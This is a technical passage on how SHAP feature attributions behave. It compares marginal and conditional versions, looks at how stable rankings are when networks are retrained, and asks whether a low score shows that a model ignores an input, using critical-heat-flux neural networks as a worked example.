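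Aas and colleagues extended Kernel SHAP to draw values for the missing inputs that fit the known ones, and tested several ways of doing so on simulated data. With three Gaussian inputs and a linear model, all of these methods were more accurate than the original once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten skewed inputs and a tree-based model, the best one reduced the mean absolute error from 1.18 to 0.20. But they measured error against the conditional Shapley values, so their experiments have the same limitation as those of Janzing and colleagues. The experiments are good evidence that the original Kernel SHAP estimates conditional values badly, which matters to anyone who wants those values.

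Aas and colleagues compared the conditional and marginal versions on real data, using a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 inputs, such as the average balance and the largest balance on an account. The two versions gave similar attributions for inputs that were almost independent of the others, but very different ones for heavily dependent inputs. For one customer, the group of inputs that raised the predicted risk the most under the conditional version lowered it the most under the marginal version. Aas and colleagues consider the conditional explanation more trustworthy, but acknowledge that the true attributions are unknown in this example.

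### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither marginal nor conditional values are right in general. They recommend marginal values for understanding a particular model and conditional values for learning about the world that produced the data.

Their first case is a bank that rejects loan applicants. They trained a model on real loans, ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution, and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. This result is almost guaranteed because their model is linear, so an input's marginal attribution is exactly the change in the prediction from replacing that input with its average. Still, the case shows that changing an input the model doesn't use won't help an applicant.

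The second case is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the rest. Conditional values also gave credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had dropped, so they recovered more of the 40 genes at every position in the ranking and would be more useful to a researcher choosing genes for further tests.

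Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit by keeping the marginal rule and replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated inputs. Ranking by marginal values then identified more of the genes than it had with the Lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. A marginal ranking therefore depends partly on how the training method spreads weight among correlated inputs, and the rankings of pressure and quality could differ between two CHF networks only because their training settings differ.

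Credit for unused inputs can also be useful. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a mortality model, but the conditional version still gave it credit because waist circumference and other inputs carry similar information. An auditor could use this to detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a forbidden input such as race.

The engineer comparing the pure network with the hybrid is asking the same kind of question as the bank, which favours the marginal version. The engineer wants to know how two particular functions use five inputs, and some of the links between those inputs will change in rod bundles. Conditional values calculated from the tube data would also reflect how the laboratories chose their test conditions. For example, the longest tubes all had moderate mass fluxes, so heated length would get credit for what it reveals about mass flux, even in a network that ignored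 heated length.

However, calling the marginal version "true to the model" slightly overstates the case. The network's outputs for physically impossible water conditions are part of its function, but nobody will ever use them. If a ranking changes when the engineer excludes such rows, the ranking isn't a reliable guide to how the network behaves in a reactor.

"True to the data" has a similar problem if an engineer who wants to learn about boiling uses conditional values, as the gene study did. These values treat a link between two inputs the same way whether it comes from the laws of thermodynamics or from a laboratory's stock of tubes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a version of Shapley values that depends on why the inputs are linked. It matches the marginal version if a common cause explains the link, and the conditional version if the inputs affect each other in a cycle.

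### What happens to the axioms

Both versions satisfy the Shapley axioms, because the axioms constrain the value function rather than the model. Sundararajan and Najmi also check which axioms hold for the model itself, and the conditional version does badly on that test. They fitted a linear model of diabetes that used only three of ten inputs, and the conditional version gave credit to the other seven.

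Conditional attributions can also get the direction of an effect wrong. In one of their examples, the model is $f=100x+y$ and the data contain three equally common rows, with $(x,y)$ equal to (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $y$ always raises the output. But when $x=1$, the conditional attribution of $y$ falls from about +16 at $y=0$ to about −8 at $y=1$. This happens because $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$, so $y=0$ gets credit for part of the effect of $x=1$. An engineer who plotted conditional attributions against pressure could misread the direction of a network's response in the same way.

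Sundararajan and Najmi also report that the conditional version violates linearity, the property that lets the engineer split the hybrid's attributions into a part for the table and a part for the correction. In their example, each of two functions uses one input, and they explain each function with only that input before adding the functions together. This objection is easier to answer, because the attributions would have added up if they had explained all the functions with both inputs. For the hybrid, the engineer therefore has to include all five inputs when explaining the lookup table, although the table uses only three. Heated length will then receive some conditional credit in the table's attributions, even though the table doesn't use it.

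Conditional values are hard to estimate directly from continuous data. If no two tests have exactly the same pressure, the only row that matches a known pressure is the test itself. Knowing any single input then appears to determine the prediction, so every input gets the same attribution. Conditional values therefore require a model of how the inputs depend on each other, and errors in that model lead to errors in the attributions.

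Sundararajan and Najmi instead propose replacing missing inputs with the values from one fixed reference case. They prove that only this method satisfies a longer list of axioms. Besides symmetry, linearity and zero credit for unused inputs, the axioms require that changing an input's units doesn't change the attributions, and that raising an input never lowers its attribution when the model's output can only rise with it. Averaging over many reference cases gives the marginal version, which keeps most of these properties. But none of the axioms requires the inputs to be realistic, and a single reference case can produce impossible combinations as easily as many can.

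### An open dispute

Researchers still don't agree on which version to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and leaves out the marginal one. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) also define SHAP through conditional expectations in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*. But *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal version. It develops statistics for conditional importance and criticises marginal values for inflating the importance of correlated inputs, but accepts that marginal values have a principled causal meaning. If a paper says only "SHAP values", readers can't tell which version the researchers used.

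Some newer proposals offer a compromise. *RelShap* (2026) deals with inputs that obey a known formula. In its example, the model is $\alpha X_1+\beta X_2$ and $X_1$ determines $X_2$. When $X_1$ is known, the method fills in the correct $X_2$, and half of the marginal credit for $X_2$ moves to $X_1$. This seems well suited to steam tables, where pressure and enthalpy determine quality. However, when only $X_2$ is known in the example, the method still draws $X_1$ independently of it, so some impossible combinations remain.

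*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes another approach, which replaces conditional expectations with a different kind of projection that accounts for dependence between inputs. According to the paper, the choice of value function is central to whether an explanation is legitimate or misleading.

The conditional version has a separate weakness when inputs are redundant. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* proves that if $m-1$ extra inputs carry the same information as one that the model uses, that input keeps only $1/m$ of its credit. A CHF analyst could therefore halve an input's apparent importance by adding an exact duplicate to the input list, without changing the network. Adding a duplicate that the network does not use leaves the marginal values unchanged.

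Engineers can sometimes avoid the dispute by choosing independent inputs. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of models that stand in for slow simulations, notes that correlated inputs are generally not an issue in design exploration, where an engineer can choose which combinations to run. The two versions agree when inputs are independent, so Chen and colleagues suggest looking for independent factors behind dependent inputs. Engineers have less freedom with the CHF data because those experiments finished long ago.

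Neither version solves a problem that arises even when inputs are independent. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. If any input is missing, the expected output is zero, so all inputs get equal shares of every prediction, whatever their values. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5, even though raising the second by one unit would change the output a hundred times as much as raising the first by one unit.

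### What analysts made of the versions

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared how well eight Shapley variants help people judge cases. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, judged cases with explanations from these variants or with none. Across 3,735 reviews, no variant reliably improved the participants' accuracy.

The variants did affect people's confidence in their decisions. With conditional explanations, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times those with no explanation, but accuracy did not improve. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk that such explanations encourage people to trust a model too much.

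Participants rated a version called joint-marginal the clearest, with odds of a "clear" rating 1.52 times the average. Kernel SHAP normally uses a different rule, which the study calls marginal. Its odds were 1.18 times the average, too close to average to rule out chance. The joint-marginal version draws each missing input separately, so it also breaks the links among the missing inputs and can create even more impossible combinations than the marginal rule. People can evidently find an explanation clear even when it uses unrealistic inputs.

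The comparison was not quite even, because the study used a trained model to approximate the attributions quickly, and this model was less accurate for the conditional version. It picked the correct top input 63% of the time for the conditional version and about 80% for the marginal one, so participants saw less accurate conditional explanations. They also judged individual cases, such as financial transactions, rather than comparing two models. For the CHF networks, the study is mainly a reason not to choose a version by how convincing its bar charts look.

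## Would the same network, trained again, give the same ranking?

Training a neural network starts from random weights, so training the pure CHF network twice on the same data produces two different networks. Furlong and colleagues trained each of their networks 20 times to measure its error, but a ranking of inputs usually comes from a single run. If pressure ranks above diameter in some of the 20 pure networks and below it in others, a difference in ranking between one pure network and one hybrid may come from the starting weights instead of the architecture.

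Near-equivalent models have almost the same accuracy but may use their inputs differently. Researchers call a collection of them a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

### How retraining moves credit

The linear stand-in for the pure network, $500G-800x+100D$, is enough to show the problem. Mass flux $G$ and quality $x$ are standardised, and quality has the taller bar (638 against 399). Adding 200 to both coefficients gives $700G-600x+100D$, which puts mass flux first (559 against 479). This changes each prediction by $200(G+x)$, and the typical size of the change depends on the correlation between the two inputs:

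| Correlation of mass flux and quality | Typical change in prediction (kW/m²) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 283 |
| −0.63, as in the CHF data | 172 |
| −0.99 | 28 |

When the correlation is close to −1, a high mass flux nearly always comes with a low quality, so the two changes cancel. Training only compares predictions with measured CHF, so these two models would have almost the same error, and the random start might decide between them. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) calculate how far credit can move between two inputs in a linear model before the error rises by a given amount. This distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the size of the correlation, so it is ten times as large at 0.99 as for independent inputs, but only 1.6 times as large at 0.63. A change of 172 would probably show up in the CHF network's error, so linear correlation alone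 allows only limited swaps of credit.

Training constrains a nonlinear network less, because it doesn't determine the network's output for physically impossible inputs. Networks A and B in the previous section agreed on every real test, but Kernel SHAP ranked pressure and quality in opposite orders for them. Retraining the same network from a new random start can change the ranking in the same way, without changing the error on real tests.

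Much of the evidence on retraining comes from boosted trees, which are models built from many small decision trees trained one after another. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe how each tree fits the errors left by earlier trees. If the first tree happens to split on one of two correlated inputs, the remaining errors make later trees slightly more likely to split on the same input, so its share of the credit grows with every round. In their simulations, credit became more concentrated as they added trees to a single sequence, but not when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models.

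### How often the order changes

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs, many of which describe the same geometry, such as radius, perimeter and area. They ranked each network's inputs with Kernel SHAP and checked the order of all 435 pairs of inputs. The flip rate of a pair is the share of networks that put the two inputs in the less common order, so it can't exceed 50%. They called a pair unstable if its flip rate was above 10%, meaning that at least three of the 20 networks disagreed with the rest.

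To find out how much of this came from Kernel SHAP, they also kept one network fixed and explained it 20 times with different random background rows.

| What changed between runs | Unstable pairs | Mean flip rate | Flip rate of largest perimeter and largest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 380 (87%) | 28% | 40% |
| 50 background rows | 47 (11%) | 3% | 0% |
| 200 background rows | 18 (4%) | 2% | 0% |

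More background data therefore would not have fixed most of the instability. Hwang and colleagues distinguish randomness in the explanation method, which is noise, from differences in attributions between retrained models, which may reflect real differences in how the models behave. In practice the two usually occur together.

Other explanation methods show the same pattern. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) applied counterfactual explanations, which look for input changes that would change the prediction, to networks trained on data from four online courses. Changing the network's random seed, the number that fixes its random choices, changed the importance scores a lot. Changing the explanation method's seed had much less effect, and almost none for two of the courses. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) had already proposed a consistency score for networks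 with identical architectures, based on the average distance between their explanations of the same cases.

The figure of 87% is probably too high for retraining alone. Caraker and colleagues also split the data into new training and test sets for each seed, so the networks differed in their training data and in the cases Kernel SHAP explained. For boosted trees, they found that 162 of the 435 pairs were unstable when the split changed, compared with 102 when all 50 models used the same training and test data. They attribute the difference to the test sets, although the training data also stopped changing.

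They report no such check for the neural networks. If the number of unstable pairs fell by the same proportion, about 240 would remain, or 55%. That is a guess, but it is five times the 11% from Kernel SHAP noise.

### A short proof and its assumption

Caraker and colleagues argue that the problem has no complete solution. They define three properties that one would like a ranking to have:

- **Faithful:** if an input has a taller bar than another in a given model, it ranks higher.
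- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every near-equivalent model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of inputs in some order, with no ties.

The proof assumes that for two linked inputs, such as pressure and quality, one near-equivalent model has a taller bar for pressure and another has a taller bar for quality. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say pressure. A stable ranking then puts pressure first for both models. But a faithful ranking has to put quality first for the second model, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

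The proof is correct, and Caraker and colleagues have also checked it by computer, but the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that two models give different rankings, since no single ranking can match both. They say much the same in an appendix that compares their theorem with Arrow's theorem on voting. The theorem applies to the CHF networks only if such a pair of models exists.

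The main argument for the assumption uses symmetry. It applies when swapping two inputs throughout the data would leave all the statistical relationships unchanged, including those with the output. For any model that gives the first input a taller bar, swapping the two inputs' connections then produces a model that has the same expected error but gives the second input the taller bar. If the training method also treats the two inputs alike, each order should come up half the time.

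The symmetry argument works for two interchangeable measurements of the same thing, but pressure and quality aren't interchangeable. A network with their connections swapped would predict CHF very badly. The argument also doesn't depend on the inputs being correlated, so it applies just as well to two independent inputs with equal effects. Correlation affects how much credit can shift between the inputs, but their order can reverse only if that shift is large enough to overcome the gap between their bars.

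The breast cancer networks are consistent with this. Under the paper's grouping, 301 of the input pairs (about 69%) have both inputs in the same correlated group. Since 380 pairs were unstable, at least 79 unstable pairs had inputs from different groups.

Caraker and colleagues also report cases, all with boosted trees, in which correlated inputs kept their order:

| Data and inputs | Correlation | Result |
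|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans: age and length of credit history | 0.86 | Stable |
| Simulated credit data: income and credit score | 0.98 | No flips in 25 models |
| Breast cancer: mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | Flip rate of 2% |

In each case, one input mattered clearly more than the other. The Iris data had no unstable pairs, and a California housing dataset had one out of 28. Boosted trees trained without random sampling gave identical rankings for all 50 seeds, because their training had no other source of randomness.

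The paper's abstract overstates these results when it calls the ranking of collinear pairs a coin flip. A high flip rate requires two inputs of similar importance and some freedom for credit to move between them. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair with a flip rate above 10%, but only 35% of the datasets with fewer than 20 inputs did. Datasets with fewer inputs have fewer pairs that could flip, and the CHF data have only ten pairs. Mass flux and quality probably stay ranked above the other inputs when the gaps in importance are large, while diameter, heated length and pressure are more likely to swap ranks.

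### The flip rate and the paired statistic

Suppose an engineer trains $M$ networks of one architecture. For network $i$, let $D_i$ be the height of the pressure bar minus the height of the diameter bar. The paired statistic compares the average gap with its uncertainty:

$$Z=\frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt M}$$

Here $\bar D$ is the average of the gaps and $s$ is their standard deviation. Both bars come from the same network, so a run that raises both of them by the same amount doesn't affect the gap. If the gaps roughly follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the flip rate is

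$$\text{flip rate}\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. An average gap as large as the standard deviation gives a flip rate of 16%, and a gap half as large gives 31%. Caraker and colleagues compared the formula with 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It was accurate when the ratio $|\mu|/\sigma$ was above 0.5, but for smaller ratios it predicted an average flip rate of 40% when the real figure was 18%.

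Papers also use a second definition of the flip rate, the share of pairs of networks that disagree about the order. If 10% of networks have the less common order, two new networks will disagree 18% of the time. *The Attribution Impossibility* uses both definitions in different experiments, so it helps to check which one a number uses.

Caraker and colleagues treat a pair as stable once $Z$ reaches 1.96. That threshold helps decide whether the average gap is real, but not whether a single network's ranking is reliable. $Z$ grows with the square root of the number of networks, while the flip rate of a single network does not depend on how many others the engineer trains. With 25 networks, a $Z$ of 1.96 corresponds to a ratio of only 0.39, and by their formula about 35% of individual networks would still have the opposite order. An engineer who plans to explain one network therefore needs the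 flip rate.

The flip rate also ignores how much the values change when two inputs swap ranks. If half of all training runs produced the previous section's $f=x_1$ and the other half its $g=x_2$, the flip rate would be 50% under both the marginal and the conditional rule, although the conditional bars would barely move. Caraker and colleagues are right that conditional values don't prevent flips when two inputs have equal effects, but the changes may be too small to matter.

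### Averaging over seeds

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. They train many models, average each input's bar over all of them, and report a tie when the average gap isn't clearly different from zero. The uncertainty of an average over $M$ models is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt M$, so the average ranking has a flip rate of about $\Phi(-\sqrt M\,|\mu|/\sigma)$. Setting this to 5% gives the number of models needed, $M\approx2.71\,\sigma^2/\mu^2$.

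| Average gap divided by standard deviation | Flip rate of one network | Networks to average for a flip rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1 |
| 1 | 16% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 11 |
| 0.15 | 44% | about 120 |

The last row matches the least stable pair in their breast cancer data, largest perimeter and largest area, for boosted trees. They measured how often the average ranking of this pair flipped:

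| Models averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 44.8% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |

The flip rate is zero at 50 models because the team had trained only 50 models for this test. Every draw of 50 therefore contains the same models and gives the same average, so the order can't change. This zero is not evidence that 50 models are enough. By the team's formula, drawing 50 models with repetition would give a flip rate of about 14%, so an exact zero would be surprising. Getting the rate down to 5% would take about 120 models by the same formula. Even the 29.8% rate for sets of 25 may be too low, because two random sets of 25 from the same 50 models share about half their members.

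By Caraker and colleagues' own test, the two inputs are tied, because a ratio of 0.15 and 50 models give a $Z$ of about 1.1. Yet they also conclude that averaging all 50 models recovered the true order, with perimeter slightly ahead (0.940 against 0.901). Their general advice that 25 models bring the flip rate below 1% comes from one simulation, and another in the same paper gave 3% to 4%.

Averaging helps, and plain averaging over seeds seems to capture most of the benefit. Caraker and colleagues, working with boosted trees, tested a more elaborate procedure called DASH, which trains 200 models with varied settings and averages up to 30 that use their inputs differently. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, DASH and plain averaging both had a stability score of about 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the best single model. On the breast cancer data, the scores were 0.93 for DASH, 0.86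 for plain averaging and 0.38 for the best single model. Plain averaging is also easier to interpret when comparing two architectures, because varying the settings would change the architectures themselves.

An average ranking describes what a training procedure tends to produce, but the one network used in a reactor code may rank the inputs differently. The engineer can avoid this mismatch by deploying all 20 networks and averaging their predictions. Because Shapley values are additive, the combined model's attributions are exactly the averages of the 20 networks' signed attributions. As with the two parts of the hybrid, the engineer has to combine the signed attributions before taking absolute values. Retraining all 20 networks could still change the combined model's ranking, but usually by less than retraining a single network would change its ranking.

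### Two seeds or two architectures?

A difference between the pure network and the hybrid means little unless it is larger than the difference between two training runs of the pure network. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) measured differences both between models and between runs of the same model. The study trained six models 100 times each to predict whether medical supplies travelled by air or by surface transport, and used Kernel SHAP to rank the 47 inputs in the first 20 runs of each model. To compare two lists of the top five inputs, it divided the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists with three inputs in common score 3/7, or 0.43.

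| Comparison | Average overlap of the top five |
|---|---|
| Two runs of the baseline neural network | 0.38 |
| Two runs of the random forest | 0.76 |
| Two runs of the boosted trees | 0.80 |
| Two different models, each averaged over 20 runs | 0.44 |

Two runs of the baseline network typically shared fewer than three of their top five inputs. Anyone comparing a single run of this network with a single run of another model could easily mistake the effect of the seed for an effect of the architecture. Averaging over 20 runs removed most of the seed's effect from the 0.44, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.38. A fair comparison would compare pairs of single runs from different models with pairs of single runs from the same model.

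As in the breast cancer experiments, the runs differed in more than the network. Each seed also changed the training data, the test data and the background of 25 cluster centres. Kernel SHAP sampled only 400 coalitions of the 47 inputs. Balfaqih and Arief checked their implementation against exact values for a linear model and found almost perfect agreement. But Kernel SHAP's sampling error disappears for models without interactions, such as linear ones, so this check doesn't show how noisy the neural networks' attributions were.

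Neural networks can also give very consistent rankings when retrained. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, trained networks on thousands of matches from Europe's top leagues to predict the goal difference from 17 counts, such as shots on target and successful passes. Rankings from five seeds had an average Spearman correlation of 0.91, even though each seed also changed the background data. The study used DeepExplainer instead of Kernel SHAP.

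When the team used the same networks to explain 17 university matches in Taiwan, the average correlation between seeds fell to 0.23. Tsai and colleagues suggest that university football may not have a settled order of what matters. However, a random forest explained on the same matches still had a correlation of 0.99 between seeds, which suggests that the networks were the cause. They had been trained on professional matches, and different seeds probably led them to extrapolate differently.

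Moving CHF networks from tubes to rod bundles is a similar step. Consistent rankings on tube tests wouldn't guarantee consistent rankings on bundles, so an engineer who wants to explain bundle predictions should check flip rates on bundle data too.

Studies of other kinds of data use designs that would suit the CHF networks. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained several image models to predict how authentic people find a picture, using ten random seeds for each model. They compared the ten heatmaps of important image regions within each architecture, then averaged them before comparing architectures. The heatmaps were mostly stable within an architecture but generally agreed weakly between architectures, even when accuracy was similar. Averaging had reduced the effect of the seeds, so the remaining disagreement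 is good evidence that the architectures differ. However, they retrained only a small final part of each model, and retraining the whole model might produce more variation.

In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) studied how a network's layer sizes affect SHAP rankings of biological molecules, repeating each setting ten times. They added meaningless inputs to one part of the data and checked how far the ranking of the real ones moved. Adjusting the layer sizes to the new inputs kept the ranking steadier when the layers were small, but leaving the sizes alone worked better when they were large. The repeated runs showed that both patterns stood out from the variation between seeds.

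### A small example with five seeds

Suppose the engineer trains five pure networks and five hybrids, and explains the final CHF predictions of all ten with the same background data and the same tests. These are invented heights for two of the bars, in kilowatts per square metre:

| Run | Pure: pressure | Pure: diameter | Gap | Hybrid: pressure | Hybrid: diameter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
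| 1 | 150 | 110 | +40 | 130 | 140 | −10 |
| 2 | 120 | 130 | −10 | 145 | 125 | +20 |
| 3 | 160 | 120 | +40 | 115 | 150 | −35 |
| 4 | 110 | 125 | −15 | 150 | 130 | +20 |
| 5 | 140 | 115 | +25 | 120 | 145 | −25 |
| Average | 136 | 120 | +16 | 132 | 138 | −6 |

If the engineer had only the first run of each network, they would report that pressure matters more than diameter in the pure network and less than diameter in the hybrid. Using only the second runs would reverse both rankings.

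In both architectures, two of the five networks have the less common order, a flip rate of 40%. For the pure networks, the gaps have a standard deviation of 26.8, so $Z=16/(26.8/\sqrt5)\approx1.3$. For the hybrids, $Z$ is about 0.5. With five runs, the threshold should be about 2.8 instead of 1.96, because the standard deviation is uncertain. Both values are below this, so neither architecture has a reliable order for these two inputs.

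The engineer can also count the pairs of networks that give different orders. Six of the ten pairs of pure networks do, as do six of the ten pairs of hybrids and 13 of the 25 pairs (52%) that combine a pure network with a hybrid. The order differs no more often between architectures than within one, so the rankings give no reason to think that the architectures differ.

The heights of the bars are more informative. Diameter averages 120 in the pure networks and 138 in the hybrids, and it varies little between runs. The difference of 18 is 3.1 times its standard error of 5.8, above the threshold of about 2.3 for samples of this size. This calculation treats the two groups as independent because run 1 of the pure network has no connection with run 1 of the hybrid. An engineer who had chosen to test diameter in advance, because of its different meaning in rod bundles, could reasonably conclude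 that it receives more credit in the hybrids. If the engineer had chosen it only after looking at all five inputs, a stricter threshold of about 3.4 would apply, and the difference would fall short.

Doing this for 20 networks of each kind is computationally feasible. With 1,000 background rows and 1,000 tests, the 30 coalitions require 30 million outputs per network, or 1.2 billion for all 40. That is about a third more outputs than Hwang and colleagues needed for their day-long run, and the CHF networks have only five inputs.

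## Does a low score mean that a network ignores an input?

Averaging over many training runs can make a low score reliable, but it doesn't show whether a network ignores the input. If pressure has a tiny mean absolute SHAP value in all 20 pure networks, an engineer might conclude that the networks ignore pressure and drop it from the inputs.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) found in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that an input with a low score can still matter, even when the score is exactly zero. If a network does ignore an input, however, the input's marginal attributions are always zero.

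### A score of zero for an input that matters

Their example is a function of two inputs whose data lie on a ring. The SHAP value of the first input is zero at every point on the ring. Yet points with the same second input can have different outputs, so the function does depend on the first.

To see how this can happen, suppose a CHF network receives only pressure and quality, and the data contain four equally common tests. The table gives invented outputs, with the four tests in bold and the combinations missing from the data in plain type.

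| | Low pressure | Medium pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2,900 | **2,000** | 1,100 |
| Medium quality | **1,700** | 2,000 | **2,300** |
| Low quality | 2,900 | **2,000** | 1,100 |

Take the test at low pressure and medium quality. Its prediction is 1,700 and the baseline is 2,000.

- If pressure becomes known first, Kernel SHAP combines the low pressure with qualities from the background. Half of these are medium and the rest are high or low, so the expected output is 2,300. The effect of pressure is +300.
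- If quality becomes known first, the expected output stays at 2,000. Adding pressure then lowers it to 1,700, an effect of −300.

The average is zero, so pressure's SHAP value in this test is 0 and quality's is the whole −300. Pressure's value is also 0 in the other three tests, which makes its mean absolute SHAP value 0 and quality's 150. But pressure alone determines the prediction in every real test, and quality adds nothing, so this ranking of the two inputs is backwards.

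The cancellation comes from the corners of the table, where raising the pressure lowers the output instead of raising it. No real test is in a corner, but Kernel SHAP evaluates the network there because it splices rows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their ring function with a linear program, a standard optimisation method. Because SHAP values are linear in a function's outputs, the researchers could require SHAP values of zero at every real point while maximising the difference between two real outputs.

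Training is unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation by accident. A partial cancellation only requires the network to extrapolate in the wrong direction, which the training data do little to prevent. Someone could also produce a cancellation on purpose. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues describe models that Slack and colleagues built in 2020 to discriminate illegally on real cases. The models behaved differently on spliced rows, so Kernel SHAP made them look fair.

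### Shuffling the columns

Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a function is independent of an input across what they call the extended support if and only if the input's SHAP value is zero at every point there. The extended support contains every combination of the values that the inputs take individually, which in the example means all nine cells. In the corners of the table, the SHAP value of pressure is +600 or −600, which shows that the network uses pressure.

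Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before running Kernel SHAP, and to use the shuffled rows both as the background and as the cases to explain. In the example, this raises pressure's score from 0 to 150, the same as quality's.

They also give a guarantee for scores that are small but not zero. If a function has $d$ inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, and an input's score on the shuffled distribution is at most $\epsilon$, then some function that doesn't use the input approximates the original with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$. A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for Kernel SHAP itself, even when it estimates Shapley values poorly.

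The bound is loose at the scale of CHF. Suppose a network with five inputs has outputs between 0 and 16,000 kilowatts per square metre. A score of 16 gives $\epsilon=0.001$, which allows a typical difference of about 2,500. The bound guarantees a typical difference of at most 100 only if the score is about 0.025 or less. The real loss from dropping an input may be much smaller than the bound, but the bound alone will rarely justify dropping one.

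The guarantee also covers the average over shuffled rows, not over real tests. In the example, the real combinations make up half of the shuffled rows, so the mean squared difference on real tests could be twice the bound. This factor can be larger when the inputs depend on each other more strongly.

Many shuffled rows describe physically impossible conditions. Ordinary Kernel SHAP starts from a real test, but the shuffled version also explains predictions for liquid water below absolute zero. In the example, the new score for pressure comes entirely from the corners, where pressure's effect has the wrong direction. A network that ignored pressure in all physically possible conditions could still get a high score. A very low score on shuffled data is therefore useful evidence that a network ignores an input, but a high score may reflect extrapolation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that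 better methods exist for choosing which inputs to drop, and that they wanted to give a common practice a sounder basis.

### What an average hides

A low score can be misleading even if every row is realistic. Suppose the attribution of pressure has a size of 2 megawatts per square metre in 5% of tests and 0.05 in the rest. Its mean absolute SHAP value is

$$0.05\times2+0.95\times0.05\approx0.15$$

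An input with an attribution of 0.2 in every test would rank above pressure, even though pressure has ten times as large an effect in the tests where it matters most.

Pressure could plausibly behave like this in a CHF network. The latent heat of water falls to zero as the pressure approaches the critical point, at about 22 MPa, so the network might respond strongly to pressure near that point and weakly at lower pressures. The ranking would then depend on how many high-pressure tests the laboratories ran. If these made up 8% of the data instead of 5%, pressure would move ahead in the ranking.

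The root mean square of the attributions is 0.45 for pressure and 0.2 for the other input. This reverses the ranking, but it isn't a better summary for every purpose, because a few extreme tests can determine the order. An engineer who cares about a particular operating range can average over only the tests in that range, for both networks.

### Changing a prediction or improving it

The mean absolute SHAP value is calculated without the measured CHF, so an input can have a high value and still make the predictions worse. Suppose the true outcome is $y=x_1$, but a badly trained model predicts $f=x_1+x_2$, where the two inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Both inputs have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.80, even though $x_2$ contributes only error.

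Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed a method called SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) that measures the contribution to accuracy. It applies Shapley's rule to a different value function, the reduction in the model's average loss:

$$v_f(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr]$$

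Here $Y$ is the measured outcome, $\ell$ is a loss such as squared error, and $f_S(X_S)$ is the model's expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. For the badly trained model, the coalitions have these values:

| Known inputs | Expected output | Mean squared error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | $x_2$ | 2 | −1 |
| Both | $x_1+x_2$ | 1 | 0 |

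Averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ a SAGE value of +1 and $x_2$ a value of −1. The negative value shows that $x_2$ is harmful, which the bars for $x_1$ and $x_2$ could not show.

A SAGE value of zero doesn't mean that a model ignores an input either. If the outcome is $y=x$ and the model predicts $2x$, its squared error is the same as if it always predicted the average. The input gets a SAGE value of zero because the model responds to it twice as strongly as it should.

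Covert and colleagues define SAGE with the conditional rule for missing inputs but used the marginal rule in their experiments, so spliced rows affect SAGE in practice too. They acknowledge that under the marginal rule, the values reflect the information in each input less and the model's mechanism more.

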